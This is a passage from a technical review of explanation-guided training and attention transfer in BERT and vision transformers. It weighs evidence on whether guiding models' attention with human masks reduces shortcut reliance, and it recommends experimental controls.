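When 75% of the reviews contained the shortcut, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that guidance from human-marked words raised F1 on unmodified reviews by 28 points, while guidance from random words raised it by 2. They also kept the shortcut's punctuation out of the random selection, so both kinds of guidance drew attention away from the shortcut. The advantage of human marking must therefore come from pointing the model to useful words.

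But BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time it indicated the wrong answer. As in the linear example, the network had learned to use better evidence but still relied on the shortcut. The advantage also depended on the loss. When the loss required only that marked words rank above the others, random words did about as well at 75% and better at 50%.

### Copying a teacher's attention

In another group of experiments, a new ViT learns to copy a pretrained teacher's attention while learning everything else from scratch. These experiments use no masks, but they test whether a network whose attention looks good also performs well.

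Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested attention transfer with 20 teachers from 11 families. Compared with training from scratch, copying attention helped with seven families and hurt by up to 5.1 points with the other four. The effect carried over to shifted data. On ImageNet-A, a DINO teacher raised accuracy from 9.2% to 17.2%, while a teacher from the newer DINOv2 family lowered it to 6.0%.

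How well a teacher's attention located objects didn't predict whether the teacher helped the student. In a test with bounding boxes, DeiT, a helpful teacher, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2, a harmful one, scored 69.8%. Qin and colleagues traced the failures to architectural components, such as learned scaling factors, that the harmful teachers had and the student lacked. Adding untrained versions of them to the student turned the losses into gains for all four families. One of these modified students became more accurate while its localisation score fell from 68.2% to 51.6%. Attention affects what a network learns, but the effect depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

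Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, changed the attention directly. He first compared students that copied a teacher's attention with networks fine-tuned from the same teacher's weights. By his measure, the students' attention was on average 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned networks' was, but the students were less robust. Their robustness, meaning accuracy on four shifted test sets divided by ordinary accuracy, was 1.8 to 5.8 points lower in the three pairs of runs.

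Much of the gap came from when training stopped. A rule based on ordinary accuracy had ended the copying runs after 145, 220 and 290 epochs. When Ponnock let them all run for 300 epochs, the gaps shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while the attention structure stayed almost constant. Stopping points can also affect comparisons in guidance studies. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, chose guided checkpoints by the combined loss and unguided ones by accuracy, so small differences between the two could partly reflect when training stopped.

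In the main experiment, Ponnock added a penalty that made different patches attend to more varied places. The strongest version changed this variety by about half the difference between the copying and fine-tuned networks. At equal ordinary accuracy, robustness changed by less than one point on average at each of four strengths.

This evidence is limited because there were only three runs per strength. The 95% intervals around those averages extended 2.6 to 7.7 points in each direction, so effects of a few points remain possible. The penalty also changed how varied the attention was, which is different from moving it from the background to the object. The experiment shows that one visible property of attention can change a lot without a detectable effect on robustness. A penalty that uses masks would need to be tested separately.

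### What breaks the link

The failures described so far have different causes, and each produces a different pattern in the maps. If a network's output becomes flat near each training image but the network still uses the shortcut, as in the saturation example, gradient maps improve more than maps made by hiding regions. This pattern appears in Dembinsky and colleagues' benchmark.

In other cases the output doesn't depend on the part of the computation that the map describes, or the network can send the same information another way. Then only the guided layer improves, as happened with last-layer attention in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. If guidance acts as general regularisation, accuracy improves about as much with meaningless masks. This was the case for HINT, SCR and much of Herrewijnen and colleagues' work on ordinary text. Even a correct mask can act as general regularisation,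 because a penalty on unscaled gradients may shrink all of them, as Heo and colleagues observed.

Regularisation can also raise accuracy while a local change improves the map, which looks the same as guidance that worked. A study that reports both improvements therefore hasn't yet shown that one caused the other. Ying and colleagues compared accuracy and explanation quality question by question. They found that predictions were more accurate when the explanation was both plausible and faithful, but not when it was plausible and unfaithful. They also found that tests of correct reasoning on familiar data, such as whether answers stay the same when irrelevant objects change, didn't predict held-out accuracy better than ordinary accuracy did. Such tests help diagnose a model, but they can't replace testing on shifted data.

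### When the mask is right

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalties on maps can help when the mask has a causal basis. They cite the work on segmenting crack tips, where the target explanations come from the physical stress field around the crack. Such a target describes what produces the label, whereas an object's outline may include irrelevant parts and leave out useful context.

Two experiments that changed only the mask support this reply. Rao and colleagues used opposite masks on Waterbirds-100, and Chen and colleagues switched from greyscale to human masks. But a better mask can't fix a map that misses part of the computation. Guidance needs both a mask that separates the evidence from the shortcut and a map that the network can't easily change without changing its predictions.

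### Controls for a convincing study

To credit a gain to the content of the masks, a study needs several comparisons:

- An unguided baseline with the same training length, sampling, tuning effort (including weight decay) and rule for choosing a checkpoint.
- A choice of λ that doesn't use the held-out test images. A researcher who wants to show what guidance could achieve with perfect tuning can report that figure separately.
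- Meaningless masks of the same size, with λ tuned for them too. Some should exclude the shortcut and some should include it, which separates the benefit of avoiding the shortcut from the benefit of finding the right evidence.
- Object-only training with the same masks, and a regulariser that uses no masks. The first shows whether the map adds anything to the annotation, and the second shows whether the annotation is necessary.
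- Test images in which the shortcut is absent, appears alone or points to the wrong class. These images shouldn't use the same artificial background as any extra training images.
- Maps from methods that played no part in training, including at least one that hides regions and records the output.

Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data. A large drop suggests regularisation but doesn't prove it, because a network that stops using a shortcut will also lose accuracy wherever the shortcut was the easiest way to get the right answer. Comparing the drop with the drop under meaningless masks helps distinguish the two explanations.
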